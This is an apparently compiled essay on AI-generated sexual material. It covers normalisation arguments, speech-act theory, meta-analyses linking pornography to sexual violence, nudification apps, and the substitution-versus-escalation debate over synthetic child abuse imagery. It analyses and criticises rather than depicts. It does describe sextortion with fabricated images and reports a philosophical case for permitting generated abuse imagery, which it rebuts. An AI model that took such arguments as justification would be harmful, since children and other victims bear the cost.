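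One objection to premise 2 is that adults know fiction is fiction, and readers of crime novels do not come to approve of murder. The usual reply is that readers discount the plot but absorb the background. Someone who reads a hospital novel knows that the surgeon is invented but may still believe the description of the operation. Sexual norms are often part of the background. Ronzoni (2024), in *Pornography as Illocutionary Harm*, gives the example of a young man in a television series who learned certain "moves" from pornography and is taken aback when a partner experiences them as assault. The reply is more convincing for teenagers with no other source of information than for adults with experience of their own. It also leaves open whether people who seek out such material already held the beliefs, which only studies of the material's effects can settle.

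One objection to premise 3 is that someone may come to think that pressuring a partner is normal and still never do it, because offending also depends on desire, self-control and opportunity. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) describes the claim that lifelike artificial agents normalise sexual offences as speculative, and repeats the philosopher John Danaher's point that sex robots might increase such offences, reduce them or have no effect.

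The better reply relies on the second half of the premise. A victim's friend, a police officer or a juror who believes a rape myth can do harm even if they would never commit rape. Minder and colleagues give this reason for the clause on rape myths in their constitution, saying that the myths discourage reports and weaken accountability. A small change in the beliefs of many people who will never offend could therefore matter more than a large change in those of a few who might. This also means offending rates alone could not settle the question.

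One objection to premise 4 is that films, novels and pornography sites already contain more scenes of coercion than anyone could get through in a lifetime. Defenders of the premise answer that generated material is different in kind. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that highly personalised material may reinforce an offender's distorted beliefs. A chatbot trained on users' approval also tends to go along with whatever they begin, which a film cannot do. McGlynn and colleagues fear a feedback loop, because Character.AI trains its models on users' conversations and discloses no filter for sexual violence, though it may have one. Even so, total exposure may not rise if people replace conventional pornography with material they generate.

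The problem with premise 5 is that restrictions hinder novelists and survivors writing memoirs, while the users who most want abusive material can move to open-weight models or laxer services. But many people who come across an excuse for rape in a chatbot's answer were not looking for one, and a mainstream service's choices still matter for them. A rule that prohibited only approval of abuse would also leave most novelists free to write, but it would work only if reviewers and models could distinguish approval from depiction.

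### Pornography as subordinating speech

The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's argument would not need premises 2 to 4. *How To Screw Things With Words* summarises it as the claim that pornography is itself a harm, as well as a cause of harm, because it subordinates women, partly by silencing them. In MacKinnon's words, "The free speech of men silences the free speech of women." In 1984 a United States court dismissed this reasoning as a "sleight of hand". In a 1993 article, the philosopher Rae Langton tried to show that it was at least coherent. Dombrovszki's *Pornography and Speech Act Theory* counts that article among the first positive research programmes in feminist philosophy of language.

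Langton used J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, which distinguishes between the words someone says (the locution), what the speaker does in saying them (the illocution) and the effects that follow (the perlocution). When a tennis umpire calls "Fault!", the locution is the word, the illocution is a ruling that the serve was out, and the perlocution may be the player's anger. A spectator who shouts the same word makes no ruling, because a ruling requires authority.

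Some speech acts do serious harm. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Langton calls the official speech of a racist state an act of subordination because it ranks people as inferior, legitimises discrimination against them and takes away powers such as voting. Langton suggests that pornography may do something similar to women if its audience treats it as an authority on sex.

A woman can be silenced in this sense even when she is able to speak. She says "no", but the man hears it as part of the game, so her word fails to work as a refusal. Ronzoni recounts MacKinnon's example of *Ordeal*, a memoir in which Linda Marchiano described her enslavement in the pornography industry. The book was advertised as an "erotic autobiography". McGowan points out in *On Silencing and Sexual Refusal* that if silencing of this kind violates free speech, the free-speech rights of pornographers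 conflict with those of women, and an appeal to free speech cannot by itself settle the question in the pornographers' favour.

Jennifer Saul objects in *Pornography, speech acts and context* that speech acts depend on context. She imagines a woman, Ethel, who writes "I do" on a sign and uses it in one week to marry, to promise to return library books and to confess to murder. The sign itself performs none of these acts. A pornographic film is like the sign, since a feminist lecturer can show it as evidence against pornography. Ronzoni replies that the relevant act is publication. The American Psychiatric Association sets a standard for doctors when it publishes its manual of mental disorders, and publishing pornography may set one for teenagers who use it to learn what sex is like.

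*Be What I Say* raises a different difficulty for Langton, which is that pornography cannot be the kind of ruling or permission Austin described if its content is what she says it is. This is a problem for her analysis even if pornography has great influence, because influence is not the same as the power to rule.

The reply about publication is weaker when content is generated privately. Nobody publishes the scene a user orders from a chatbot, and people seldom treat something as an expert for writing what they told it to write. But if a nineteen-year-old sincerely asks a chatbot whether a girlfriend's refusal is serious, and it answers that refusals are usually part of the game, it gives a false standard to someone who asked for a fact. McGlynn and colleagues note that many people believe in the authority of AI. Langton's argument therefore supports strict limits on what chatbots tell people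 about consent, but gives much weaker support to limits on fiction.

### Free expression and private fantasy

The traditional liberal reply, which draws on John Stuart Mill, is that the state may restrict expression only where it directly and demonstrably causes harm. Ronzoni goes further and argues that the presumption against censorship holds even if Langton is right, because the wrong lies in the power of the words and the remedy is to remove that power. To end a system in which a husband can divorce his wife by saying "I divorce you" three times, legislators would stop the words from counting as a divorce rather than forbid men to say them. Similarly, better sex education could teach young people not to treat pornography as a guide. Ronzoni accepts that this might require considerable regulation of how people encounter pornography.

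Someone chatting alone can also say that a fantasy is nobody else's business. McGlynn and colleagues consider this defence for users who share abusive characters. They answer it with *Perrin v UK*, in which the European Court of Human Rights rejected a publisher's free-expression challenge to an obscenity conviction, partly because anyone could open the website's preview page. This answer works for sharing, especially since some creators circulate such characters for status or money, but it hardly applies to a conversation that nobody else will see.

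The case against the state punishing private fantasy is therefore strong when no real person appears in the fantasy. A company's refusal to help write one is less serious, because the right to have a fantasy does not include a right to that help. Refusal still has a drawback when a few companies supply the writing tools that most people use.

### Testing the framing rule

Minder and colleagues put "Depiction ≠ endorsement" in their instructions to the model that graded the ethical comments, and told it to penalise any comment that mistook comedy for endorsement or journalism for advocacy. The distinction is clear in a court report but harder to apply when nobody in the text states the author's view.

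The narrator of a novel might describe his marriage as happy, but mention in passing that his wife now sleeps in her coat and keeps her passport in her shoe. He calls her silence at night "our understanding". He presents the marriage approvingly, but the details he reports and misreads make the novel critical of it. The novel would break a rule applied only to the narrator's words, so the rule has to be applied to the whole work.

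Models often see much less than the whole work. Minder and colleagues placed each comment at a random point in a document and let the commenting model read only the text before that point. If the coat and the passport appear in chapter nine, a model commenting in chapter two has to judge the husband by what he says about himself. A chatbot helping to write the novel a page at a time is in much the same position. It can ask the writer where the story is going, but a dishonest user can give the same answer as a novelist.

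Interactive roleplay is harder to judge. Suppose an adult user plays an attacker and the chatbot plays an invented adult victim who resists throughout. Neither says that the assault is acceptable, and the victim's distress might be read as empathetic framing. But the user is directing the scene, perhaps for pleasure, and the chatbot keeps supplying what he asks for. When the writer Laura Bates tried a rape scenario on a companion app, the character objected but did not end the conversation, according to McGlynn and colleagues. They see a wider pattern in which services treat a character's refusal as "narrative texture" and continue the scene.

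They also argue that such scenes let users rehearse abuse, a worry that could be justified even if the user's beliefs never changed. Other users have different reasons for playing out the same events. A survivor might want to practise confronting an attacker, and some adults enjoy fantasies of force that they would hate in real life. When two people act out such a fantasy, an agreement made outside the scene separates it from an assault. A chatbot has no refusal of its own to override, so the lack of such an agreement does not show that the user has wronged it. The service could still use a similar safeguard by stepping out of the story to check what the user wants, and stopping if the user begins to talk about a real person or a real plan.

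## Evidence on whether sexual material changes attitudes and behaviour

Researchers have studied pornography and sexual violence since the 1970s, and people who argue about AI-generated material mostly rely on this work. It bears on two steps of the normalisation argument, and a study may support only one of them. The first is that exposure changes what people believe, and the second is that changed beliefs lead to more offending or less help for victims.

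Dowling and Doherty (2025), in *The relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men*, reviewed this research for the Australian Institute of Criminology and added their own survey. They found mixed evidence on non-violent pornography, but more consistent evidence that watching violent pornography over a long period slightly increases the likelihood of committing sexual violence. However, every method in this field has some difficulty establishing causation.

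### Laboratory experiments

A University of Texas at San Antonio news release (UTSA, 2020) describes the usual experiment. Researchers randomly assigned men to watch violent pornography, non-violent pornography or something non-pornographic, then gave them a questionnaire on their attitudes towards women or sexual aggression. In other studies, researchers tested how aggressively the men behaved towards women in the laboratory. Random assignment tends to spread hostile men across the groups, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the films.

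Allen, D'Alessio and Brezgel pooled the results of such experiments in a 1995 meta-analysis. Dowling and Doherty report its finding that pornography, particularly violent pornography, increased non-sexual aggression, intentions to commit sexual violence and attitudes that support it. Ferguson and Hartley (2022), in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, pooled the experiments again and found only a small positive relationship with aggression for both violent and non-violent pornography. The relationship was slightly larger for violent pornography, but neither was large enough to rule out chance. The experiments on violent pornography also differed a great deal from one another.

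Researchers cannot ethically run an experiment whose outcome is a real assault, so they measure something milder, usually right after a single viewing. A man who gives harsher answers ten minutes after a film may return to his usual opinions within days.

In several experiments, pornography made aggressive responses more likely only if someone had provoked the participant before the film. One explanation is that physical arousal from the film persists and the person mistakes it for anger. This could matter a good deal during a quarrel, but it would not be normalisation, because the person's beliefs need not have changed.

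### Surveys at one point in time

Most studies rely on people's own reports of what they watch and what they have done. Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus (2016), in *A meta-analysis of pornography consumption and actual acts of sexual aggression*, pooled 22 studies from seven countries, some of which followed people over time. They found that people who used more pornography reported more sexual aggression, among both sexes and inside and outside the United States. The link was stronger for verbal than for physical aggression. The sample leans towards American men. According to a summary of the paper's methods, 14 studies came from the United States and 15 reported only on males.

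*Links of Perceived Pornography Realism with Sexual Aggression via Sexual Scripts* (Krahé, Tomaszewska and Schuster, 2021) reports an average correlation of 0.28 between pornography use and sexual aggression. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Squaring 0.28 gives about 0.08, so differences in pornography use statistically account for about 8% of the differences in sexual aggression.

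At the rate in Dowling and Doherty's survey, 127 of 1,000 men would have committed some form of sexual aggression in the past year. If the correlation between pornography use and sexual aggression is 0.28 and both traits follow a bell curve, about 87 of the 127 would be among the 500 men who watch the most pornography, and 40 among the 500 who watch the least. The rate in the heavier-watching half is about double, but 413 of those 500 men would have committed no sexual aggression that year, so how much pornography a man watches is a poor guide to whether he is dangerous. The calculation also doesn't explain why the halves differ.

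Dowling and Doherty surveyed 1,915 heterosexual Australian men aged 20 to 45 online in 2023. They asked about pornography the men had deliberately watched more than a year earlier and about sexual violence in the past year, so that the viewing came before the violence. They defined sexual violence broadly, including rape and groping but also repeatedly asking someone out after they had said no.

Men who had watched any pornography were three percentage points more likely to report sexual violence, a difference that could be due to chance. For violent pornography the gap was 11.5 points, and men who had watched it were more than twice as likely to report violence as those who had not. When Dowling and Doherty adjusted for other possible explanations, including age, self-control, abusive friends and earlier sexual violence, most of this gap disappeared and the rest could have been due to chance.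 After the adjustment, men who watched violent pornography more often were still slightly more likely to report violence.

Even this result calls for some caution. Only 2.2% of invitations to one of the two survey panels led to a completed survey, and men willing to answer such questions may be unusual. The list of violent acts in pornography included hair-pulling and did not separate films of real coercion from films of consenting adults who enjoy rough sex. If only the films of real coercion have an effect, combining the two kinds would hide some of it.

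### Do the beliefs change?

The survey also measured hostility towards women and a detached, promiscuous attitude to sex. Together these accounted for a little under half of the link between frequent viewing of violent pornography and sexual violence. They accounted for more than half of the link among men with no earlier history of sexual violence, and none of it among men with such a history.

This is roughly the pattern that someone worried about normalisation would expect if a man who had never assaulted anyone watched violent pornography, came to think less of women and then behaved worse. But Dowling and Doherty measured the attitudes in the same survey as the violence, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which came first. A man who has pressured a woman into sex has a reason to decide afterwards that women are manipulative. Liking casual sex is also different from thinking that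 coercion is acceptable, and plenty of people who have casual sex would be appalled by coercion.

*From Pornography Consumption to Sexually Violent Practices* (2025) has the same weakness. It links pornography use to violent practices during sex and attributes about 20% of the link to sexual permissiveness, more for men than for women. Holding permissive views about sex is different from excusing force, so this figure does not measure how much of the link is due to normalisation.

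Krahé and colleagues used a better measure, which comes very close to asking whether someone finds coercion acceptable. They asked 1,181 German university students to imagine that one person wants sex and the other "clearly and unequivocally" says no. The students then rated how acceptable it would be to go ahead anyway in various circumstances, for example if the person refusing was drunk or had slept with the other before.

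The students also rated how realistic pornography was and whether one could learn from it how to behave in sexual situations. Krahé and colleagues multiplied this rating by how often each student watched pornography. Students with higher scores were more accepting of coercion, which in turn was linked to both committing and experiencing sexual aggression.

One possible reason is that pornography rarely shows people objecting to aggression. Krahé and colleagues cite an analysis of 50 of the best-selling and most-rented videos of 2004 and 2005, in which 88% of scenes contained physical aggression, such as spanking or gagging. The target responded with pleasure or neutrally in 95% of cases. A viewer who takes such scenes as information would conclude that hardly anybody minds. But a student who already believes that "no" rarely means no may find the same scenes realistic because they match that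 belief.

*The Mediating Role of Rape Myths* (2024), a study of college students, suggests a much weaker link between pornography and beliefs. Among men, the correlation between how often they watched pornography with human performers and their belief in rape myths was 0.07, close to zero. The correlation between those beliefs and sexually aggressive behaviour was 0.48. Among women, the correlation between watching and beliefs was 0.15, still small.

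Taken at face value, these figures support the claim that beliefs matter for behaviour but give little support to the claim that pornography produces those beliefs, at least in young men. They come from one group of students, and researchers who pooled many studies have not settled the question either. Allen and colleagues found no association between pornography use and attitudes supporting sexual violence outside the laboratory. Hald, Malamuth and Yuen criticised that analysis, redid it in 2010 and did find an association, particularly for violent pornography. A 2024 review by Mestre-Bach and colleagues described the findings on rape myths as mixed.

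### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Ferguson and Hartley examined more than 50 studies and found no evidence of a link between non-violent pornography and sexual aggression. They found a weak correlation for violent pornography. After they corrected the one-time surveys for journals' preference for striking results, this correlation fell just below the threshold they had set for practical importance.

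Burnay, Kepes and Bushman (2022), in *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media on aggression-related thoughts, feelings, attitudes*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They pooled 166 studies with 124,236 participants and found correlations of 0.25 for violent sexualised media and 0.15 for non-violent. They judged that publication bias had not unduly affected the results.

The teams disagree partly because they counted different things. Burnay and colleagues included sexualised media other than pornography, and they counted aggressive thoughts, feelings and attitudes as well as acts. Wright and colleagues looked only at acts, but their headline figure covers pornography in general. Ferguson and Hartley separated violent from non-violent material. A large average for pornography in general could come mostly from violent material.

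The teams also disagree about which studies to trust. Ferguson and Hartley found that links tended to be weaker in studies with better methods and stronger in those with citation bias, which cited mainly research on their own side. Ferguson told UTSA that some scholars in the field were too quick to look for effects because it "feels morally right". Ferguson and Hartley's findings are a good reason to give less weight to the highest estimates, although the people grading the studies also have views about pornography that may affect their grades.

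The hardest disagreement is over what to adjust for. Hostile men commit more sexual violence, and they may also watch more violent pornography. If the hostility came first, a researcher who doesn't adjust for it will attribute to pornography violence that the hostility caused. But if the pornography made the men hostile, adjusting for hostility removes the effect the researcher is trying to measure. Wright (2021), in *Pornographic Socialization as "Selective Exposure"*, argues that researchers should stop treating such traits as confounders and study them as causes of viewing, as routes by which pornography affects viewers, or as conditions that strengthen its effect. This is right for some traits but clearly wrong for others, such as age, which pornography can't change, and a violent childhood, which it probably has little to do with.

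The estimates differ less than the conclusions people draw from them. In a press release, UTSA said the new findings suggested "no connection" between pornography and sexual violence, but Ferguson and Hartley report a weak correlation for violent pornography in their abstract. They add that the evidence cannot show whether aggressive people choose the material or the material influences them. Someone assessing the risk from one man can reasonably ignore a correlation of that size, but it is harder for a government considering millions of viewers to ignore if some of it is causal.

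### Studies that follow people

Researchers can question the same people several times to check whether their pornography use or their attitudes changed first. In a cross-lagged study, they test whether pornography use at the first interview predicts attitudes at the second, allowing for people's initial attitudes. They also test whether initial attitudes predict later pornography use, allowing for initial use.

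Wright found 25 studies of this kind. In 14 of them, earlier pornography use predicted later outcomes but not the reverse. In ten, each predicted the other, and in only one, earlier attitudes predicted later viewing but not the reverse. Wright concluded that researchers should stop routinely saying that their correlations might be due entirely to people choosing material that suits them.

This is a fair challenge to the sceptics on sexual attitudes in general, but none of the 25 studies measured sexual aggression. They measured outcomes such as casual sex, condom use, body image and views on abortion, and the most relevant here were five studies of attitudes to gender. Wright wrote or co-wrote ten of the 25. The method also does not rule out other causes. A sixteen-year-old who joins a new group of friends may start watching the same pornography as them in the spring and repeating their jokes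 about girls by the autumn. The pornography would then seem to predict the jokes even if it did not cause them.

Wright also lists studies in which pornography use predicted a later outcome, but which didn't test whether the outcome predicted later pornography use. Two of them concern sexual harassment by teenagers, one in the United States over two years and one in the Netherlands over two months. Wright compiled the list as examples of positive findings, so it can't show how often researchers looked for such a link and found nothing.

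Kohut, Landripet and Štulhofer looked for a link between pornography use and sexual aggression in two separate groups of teenage boys in Croatia. Saqib and Davidson (2023), in *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression*, report that pornography use had no effect on aggression in either group, even among the boys at highest risk. The weak measure of aggression limits this evidence against an effect. The boys answered a single question about whether they had done anything sexual in the past six months with someone who did not want it, and their answers at different times correlated at no more than 0.30. Some of this instability reflects real change, since the question covered a new period each time, but a measure this unstable could still miss a modest effect.

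Other studies that followed people over time did find a small association between violent pornography and later sexual violence. Dowling and Doherty name two, from 2011 and 2014. Ferguson and Hartley had too few such studies to pool. In their analysis, long-term studies provided particularly weak evidence overall and showed no association for non-violent pornography. Saqib and Davidson describe the correlation found by Wright and colleagues as stronger in one-time surveys than in studies that followed people, while Krahé and colleagues report no significant difference. Both can be true if the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

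### Whether some men are more susceptible

An average can hide a large effect on a few people. Under the psychologist Neil Malamuth's confluence model, men are most likely to commit sexual violence when they are hostile towards women and have a detached attitude to sex. Pornography, on this account, increases the risk among men who already have both traits and has little effect on anyone else. In an early test with 2,927 men, Malamuth and colleagues found that heavy use was more strongly linked to aggression among the men at highest risk, which is consistent with the model.

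Of ten later studies that Dowling and Doherty cite, five found a stronger link between pornography and sexual violence in men with these traits, four found no such difference and one found the opposite. Their own result also fits the model poorly, since attitudes explained more of the link in men with no history of sexual violence than in men with one.

The reason for watching may also matter. Saqib and Davidson surveyed 412 young men in North America and found that those who used pornography to manage bad moods were more likely to report sexual aggression, whether or not they were also hostile or detached. If the finding holds up, a man's loneliness or anger may matter as much as what he watches, and a rule about content would not address those feelings.

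### National crime trends

Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss reported in 2011 that recorded sexual violence in the Czech Republic fell as pornography became easier to obtain. One might expect it to rise if pornography caused a great deal of sexual violence. Researchers have reported similar declines in Japan, Hong Kong and the United States, though not all were statistically significant. Kutchinsky's earlier study of the 1970s found steady or falling rates in Denmark, Sweden and Germany but not in the United States. Ferguson and Hartley's 2009 review, *The pleasure is momentary…the expense damnable?*, noted that rape and sexual assault were declining in most industrial countries despite the growing supply of pornography.

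These figures make it hard to believe that pornography is a dominant cause of rape. They don't show that it prevents rape, although UTSA stated in its release that more available pornography "reduced sexual aggression". Over the same decades, many countries also improved policing, sex education and equality between men and women. Any of these changes could have lowered the rate of rape even if pornography raised it slightly.

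National totals also hide differences between individuals. If sexual violence fell among the many men who watch ordinary pornography but rose among a few who watch violent pornography, the total could still fall. *Problems with Aggregate Data and the Importance of Individual Differences*, a published comment on the Czech study, objects to drawing conclusions about individuals from such data.

Crime statistics are an especially poor test of normalisation. They include only the offences that police record, and victims who think nobody will take them seriously are less likely to report an assault. If a community came to see pressured sex as normal, recorded offences might fall for that reason alone. Surveys in which people report whether they have been assaulted would be a better guide.

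### What undressing apps tell their users

The meta-analyses came out between 1995 and 2022, so they hardly cover generative AI. They mostly concern films of performers the viewer has never met, whereas a nudification app lets someone make a nude picture of a colleague.

*There Are No Limits!* (Williams, 2025) examines 29 AI "undressing" apps and argues that they normalise the objectification of women. All 29 could undress women in pictures, but only 12 could undress men. *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps* (Bernard, 2025) describes how the apps attracted customers. Some presented the activity as "creative expression and storytelling" or as a way to join a community of creators. Twenty-six offered a free trial or free tier, and about two thirds rewarded users for recruiting others. Nearly all had a privacy policy, which typically promised to delete users'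 pictures or keep them only briefly. The people pictured got much less consideration, although almost half of the apps had some procedure for taking images down.

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) found much the same on 20 websites visited in July 2024. Nineteen of the sites specialised in undressing women. Only half mentioned that users should have the consent of the person pictured, and fewer asked users to confirm it. Gibson and colleagues refused to upload anyone's photograph, so they recorded what the sites advertised without testing whether it worked.

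This marketing presents a violation as harmless fun. Williams writes that the apps' messages "trivialize and even glorify" it. These findings partly reflect how Williams chose the sample, which left out apps that did not seem to exist mainly for making non-consensual images. For legal and ethical reasons, Williams also excluded apps that set no minimum age, and those apps may well be worse.

None of this shows how the marketing affects the people who see it. A man who signs up may already have thought that digitally undressing a colleague was harmless, and another may find the advertisement repellent and close the page. The recruitment rewards are perhaps the most worrying detail, because a person whose friends all use such an app has some reason to think it is normal. Finding out whether people do think so would require asking users and their friends, preferably before and after they first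 encounter an app.

### Attitudes to sexual deepfakes

Surveys can at least show how acceptable people find NSII. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 US survey by Brigham and colleagues that found strong opposition to making and sharing such images, especially when they show sexual acts. Opinions varied with respondents' gender, their views on sexual consent and the relationship to the person who made the image.

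Americans in that survey did not generally find AI-made images of this kind acceptable, but the result can't show whether opposition was growing or weakening. To find out, researchers need to ask comparable groups the same questions every year or two, ideally starting before a tool becomes popular. They should also ask what respondents think other people find acceptable, since a community's norms can shift while private opinions stay the same.

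A rise in acceptance would not by itself show that generated images caused it, since the news, the law and the general mood also change. It could help to run an experiment that randomly assigns consenting adults to one of three chatbots: one that continues a fictional scene after a character refuses sex, one that stops the scene, and one that writes about something else. A month later, participants could answer Krahé and colleagues' questions about going ahead with sex after a clear no. The delay matters because a difference that vanishes within an hour would look more like the carried-over arousal of the older experiments than a change of belief.

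Testing sexual deepfakes in the same way is more difficult. Showing participants a faked nude of someone who had not agreed to it would wrong that person. Researchers would instead need models who agree to the images, and would have to temporarily mislead participants into believing that the models had not agreed.

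## Generated sexual images of children and the dispute over substitution

Researchers could test the effects of sexual deepfakes of adults by depicting people who consent. They can't do this with sexual images of children, because children cannot consent and making the images is a crime in many countries. People who debate how AI-generated CSAM affects its users therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as national crime figures and surveys of people who look for images of real abuse.

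The substitution hypothesis is that synthetic material replaces offences against real children for some users. The escalation hypothesis is that it leads some users to more extreme material or to offences against real children. Both could be true of different people, in which case the number of people in each group would matter.

### Why the ban has no exceptions

Companies have not waited for an answer. Character.AI prohibits CSAM, and nobody can override OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors.

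Rules on other sexual content have exceptions because nurses, teachers and novelists need them. Refusing to generate realistic sexual images of children blocks almost no legitimate use. Contraception lessons and survivors' memoirs don't need such images, although a ban that also covers text can make it harder for survivors to write their memoirs.

An exception would also be unworkable. If a user says that the child in the requested picture doesn't exist, the company can't check, and the face may belong to a child he knows. The company also can't tell whether the picture would calm this user or encourage him. Once he has the file, the company can't stop him from selling it or showing it to a child he is grooming. These reasons hold whichever hypothesis is right about most users, so a company doesn't have to prove escalation to justify the ban.

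Ó Ciardha and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that the substitution argument has caused friction inside technology companies. Some staff give sexual material about fictional minors a lower priority because they think it is less harmful or worry about free expression.

### Harms to identifiable children

Ó Ciardha and colleagues sort the harms of AI-generated CSAM into seven categories. Three mostly concern identifiable children: the depiction of real children; coercion, grooming and extortion; and exploitation by other young people. The other four can arise even if the child in the picture does not exist. They are normalisation and desensitisation, a gateway to offending, weaker protection and detection, and production for profit.

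Victims of past abuse are among the children depicted. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline with legal permission to search for and assess CSAM, describes one of them in *Harm without limits* (2026), a woman in her twenties whom it calls Olivia. Her abuser took images of her when she was a young child, and they have circulated widely online. Offenders have since fine-tuned models on those images to produce new images of her. The foundation's analysts can sometimes recognise a picture as synthetic only because they know the victim and that the event never happened.

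Survivors feared being recognised before generative models existed. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% said they constantly feared that someone who had seen their images would recognise them, and 30% said this had happened. Generated images add to the number in circulation and can also misrepresent what happened. One survivor worried that altered pictures of her could make it look as if she had not been harmed.

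Other children become victims when someone alters an ordinary photograph of them. A study by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL in 11 countries estimated that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The person responsible may never have met the child. Parents therefore can't prevent this harm just by warning children not to send intimate pictures.

The same change affects extortion. A blackmailer once had to trick a child into sending a sexual picture, but can now threaten to publish a fake. The threat can work even when the child knows that the picture is false, because classmates and relatives may believe it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis of financial sextortion reports in which 11% of those with an identifiable tactic involved fabricated images.

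Many of the people making such images are children themselves. In one survey, one in ten minors said they knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. The share who had done so themselves may be smaller, since a whole class may know about the same boy. In South Korea, fakes of pupils and students spread through more than 200 schools and universities in 2024, and teenagers made up over 80% of the people police arrested.

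Young people who make deepfake nudes report motives including arousal, curiosity, peer pressure and revenge. In a survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn, 84% of teenagers and young adults recognised that these images harm the person shown. Someone can know this and still make one, or can think of it as a joke until it is shared outside the group chat. Schools need to respond to both cases, and the second may be easier to prevent.

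### Harms when no real child appears

A generated sexual image of a child who does not exist may still involve real victims. If the developer or a later user trained the model on images of abuse, the model makes use of the children in those images, even if nobody could recognise them in the result. This objection applies only to models trained on such images, so a developer could in principle answer it by excluding them from the training data.

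Better training data would not help investigators. Police who find a realistic image have to work out whether a child needs rescuing. Searching for a child who doesn't exist takes time away from helping real victims, and dismissing a photograph of real abuse as synthetic is worse. Some editing also removes details that would have helped officers find the place or the victim. The Internet Watch Foundation warns of a "deepfake defence", in which an offender claims that genuine evidence is AI-generated, though it says such arguments are limited at present.

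This harm depends on how realistic and numerous the images are, and hardly at all on how they affect viewers, so it would remain even if substitution worked for most users.

The trade in these images is also a concern because selling ready-made images and taking custom orders gives sellers a reason to keep producing. In February 2025 Europol supported an operation across 19 countries against a group distributing wholly AI-generated CSAM. The operation led to 25 arrests and identified 273 suspects. Europol said the lack of national laws on such material made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

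Some evidence suggests that people judge virtual material more leniently. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders* (Christensen and Vickery, 2023) cites a study in which 7% of participants thought CSAM should be legal and 22% thought virtual CSAM should be. In a British survey, 40% of adults either believed that AI-generated CSAM was legal or were not sure. Neither survey measured a change in opinion, so neither shows normalisation. They do suggest that a user looking for an excuse could find one that many people accept.

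### What the hotline's counts measure

The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. It placed 65% of these videos in Category A, the most serious of the three categories in UK sentencing guidelines, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it assessed that year.

The number of videos rose enormously, but the total number of images and videos grew much less. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 15,036 across 2024 and 2025, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. On that basis, the total rose by about 15%, while still images fell from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. The foundation's analysts think some offenders moved from still images to video once open video models became widely available in 2025.

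These figures cover only what one hotline found, so they vary with where its analysts search and what the public reports. The 8,029 items came from 491 reports, an average of about 16 each, so a few large collections could change the total substantially. Analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, so the most convincing fakes may be recorded as photographs. They also can't see what people make offline or exchange through encrypted services.

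The true number is almost certainly higher, but nobody can calculate it from these figures. Nobody can use them to decide between substitution and escalation either, since both hypotheses are compatible with a rapid increase in generated images.

### The case for substitution

*Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography* (Moen and Sterri, 2018) sets out the best-known case for substitution, and appeared several years before developers released open diffusion models. The two philosophers hold that sexual contact with a child is wrong because it exposes the child to a high risk of serious harm, and that making wholly computer-generated material harms no child. Using such material could still be wrong if it made offences against real children more likely, but they argue that the evidence suggests it makes them less likely. They conclude that its use can be morally permissible for people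 attracted to children, and that governments should experiment with regulated access, possibly through a psychiatrist.

They also consider John Danaher's objection that enjoying a simulation of child abuse shows a bad moral character. They answer that people do not choose such attractions, and that someone who turns to a simulation to avoid harming a child is showing concern for children. This may fairly describe some users, but not someone who makes fakes of a neighbour's daughter, and a company receiving a request cannot tell which kind of user sent it.

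Moen and Sterri's case rests mainly on evidence about offending. They cite an internet survey in which 84% of respondents called such material a useful substitute for contact with boys. They acknowledge that people may misremember or misinterpret their own behaviour. These respondents also had an obvious reason to defend what they were doing.

In a stronger six-year study, Endrass and colleagues followed people charged with possessing CSAM and found that possession alone was not a risk factor for a later contact offence among those who had never committed one. But studies based on official records miss many offences. A meta-analysis by Seto, Hanson and Babchishin found that 12% of people caught with CSAM had an official record of contact offending, whereas 55% admitted to it in studies that asked them. Even if Endrass and colleagues are right, they showed only that possession does not add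 risk, while the substitution argument requires that it reduce risk.

The evidence for a reduction in abuse comes from national trends. Sexual abuse of children fell in the Czech Republic after pornography, including material showing children, became available in 1989. The sexologist Milton Diamond reported similar patterns in other countries. These figures have the same weaknesses as the figures for rape.

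Moen and Sterri's weakest step is applying these trends to generated images on the ground that "some generalization seems likely". The trends concern whole populations with access to all sorts of pornography, so they are weak evidence about a particular man who can order any image he wants, at any hour, of any child whose photograph he has. Moen and Sterri also write that they know of no study showing the opposite correlation, but their footnote cites a Norwegian study that may show it. That study suggests that the spread of broadband in Norway increased sex crimes, including child sexual abuse, possibly through greater use of pornography.

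Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that the comparison with harm reduction for drug users fails because a clinic can give a patient a measured dose under supervision, whereas people use generated images alone and in unlimited quantities. This is a good objection to unregulated access but a weaker one to the supervised scheme that Moen and Sterri suggest. Ó Ciardha and colleagues do not rule out research on some carefully controlled material, distinct from AI-generated CSAM and not built from depictions of real children. They ask for "extraordinary evidence" before anyone accepts that AI-generated CSAM is harmless.

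### The case for escalation

Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe two routes by which generated material might lead to offending. In the first, a heavy user of legal pornography grows used to it, looks for something more taboo and reaches synthetic CSAM. In the second, a person with a long-standing attraction to children has held back because of moral beliefs or fear of prison, but tries generated images because they seem safe, and his reasons for holding back weaken. The two routes would need different kinds of prevention, because a person on the second already knows he has something to resist and might accept help.

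The beliefs that matter on the second route are excuses more than endorsements. Research on people who use CSAM suggests that they tend to play down the harm without claiming that abuse is good. "No real child was involved" is one such excuse, and it is sometimes true. The argument's weak step is from holding such beliefs to offending, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues concede that evidence directly linking the two is "scant".

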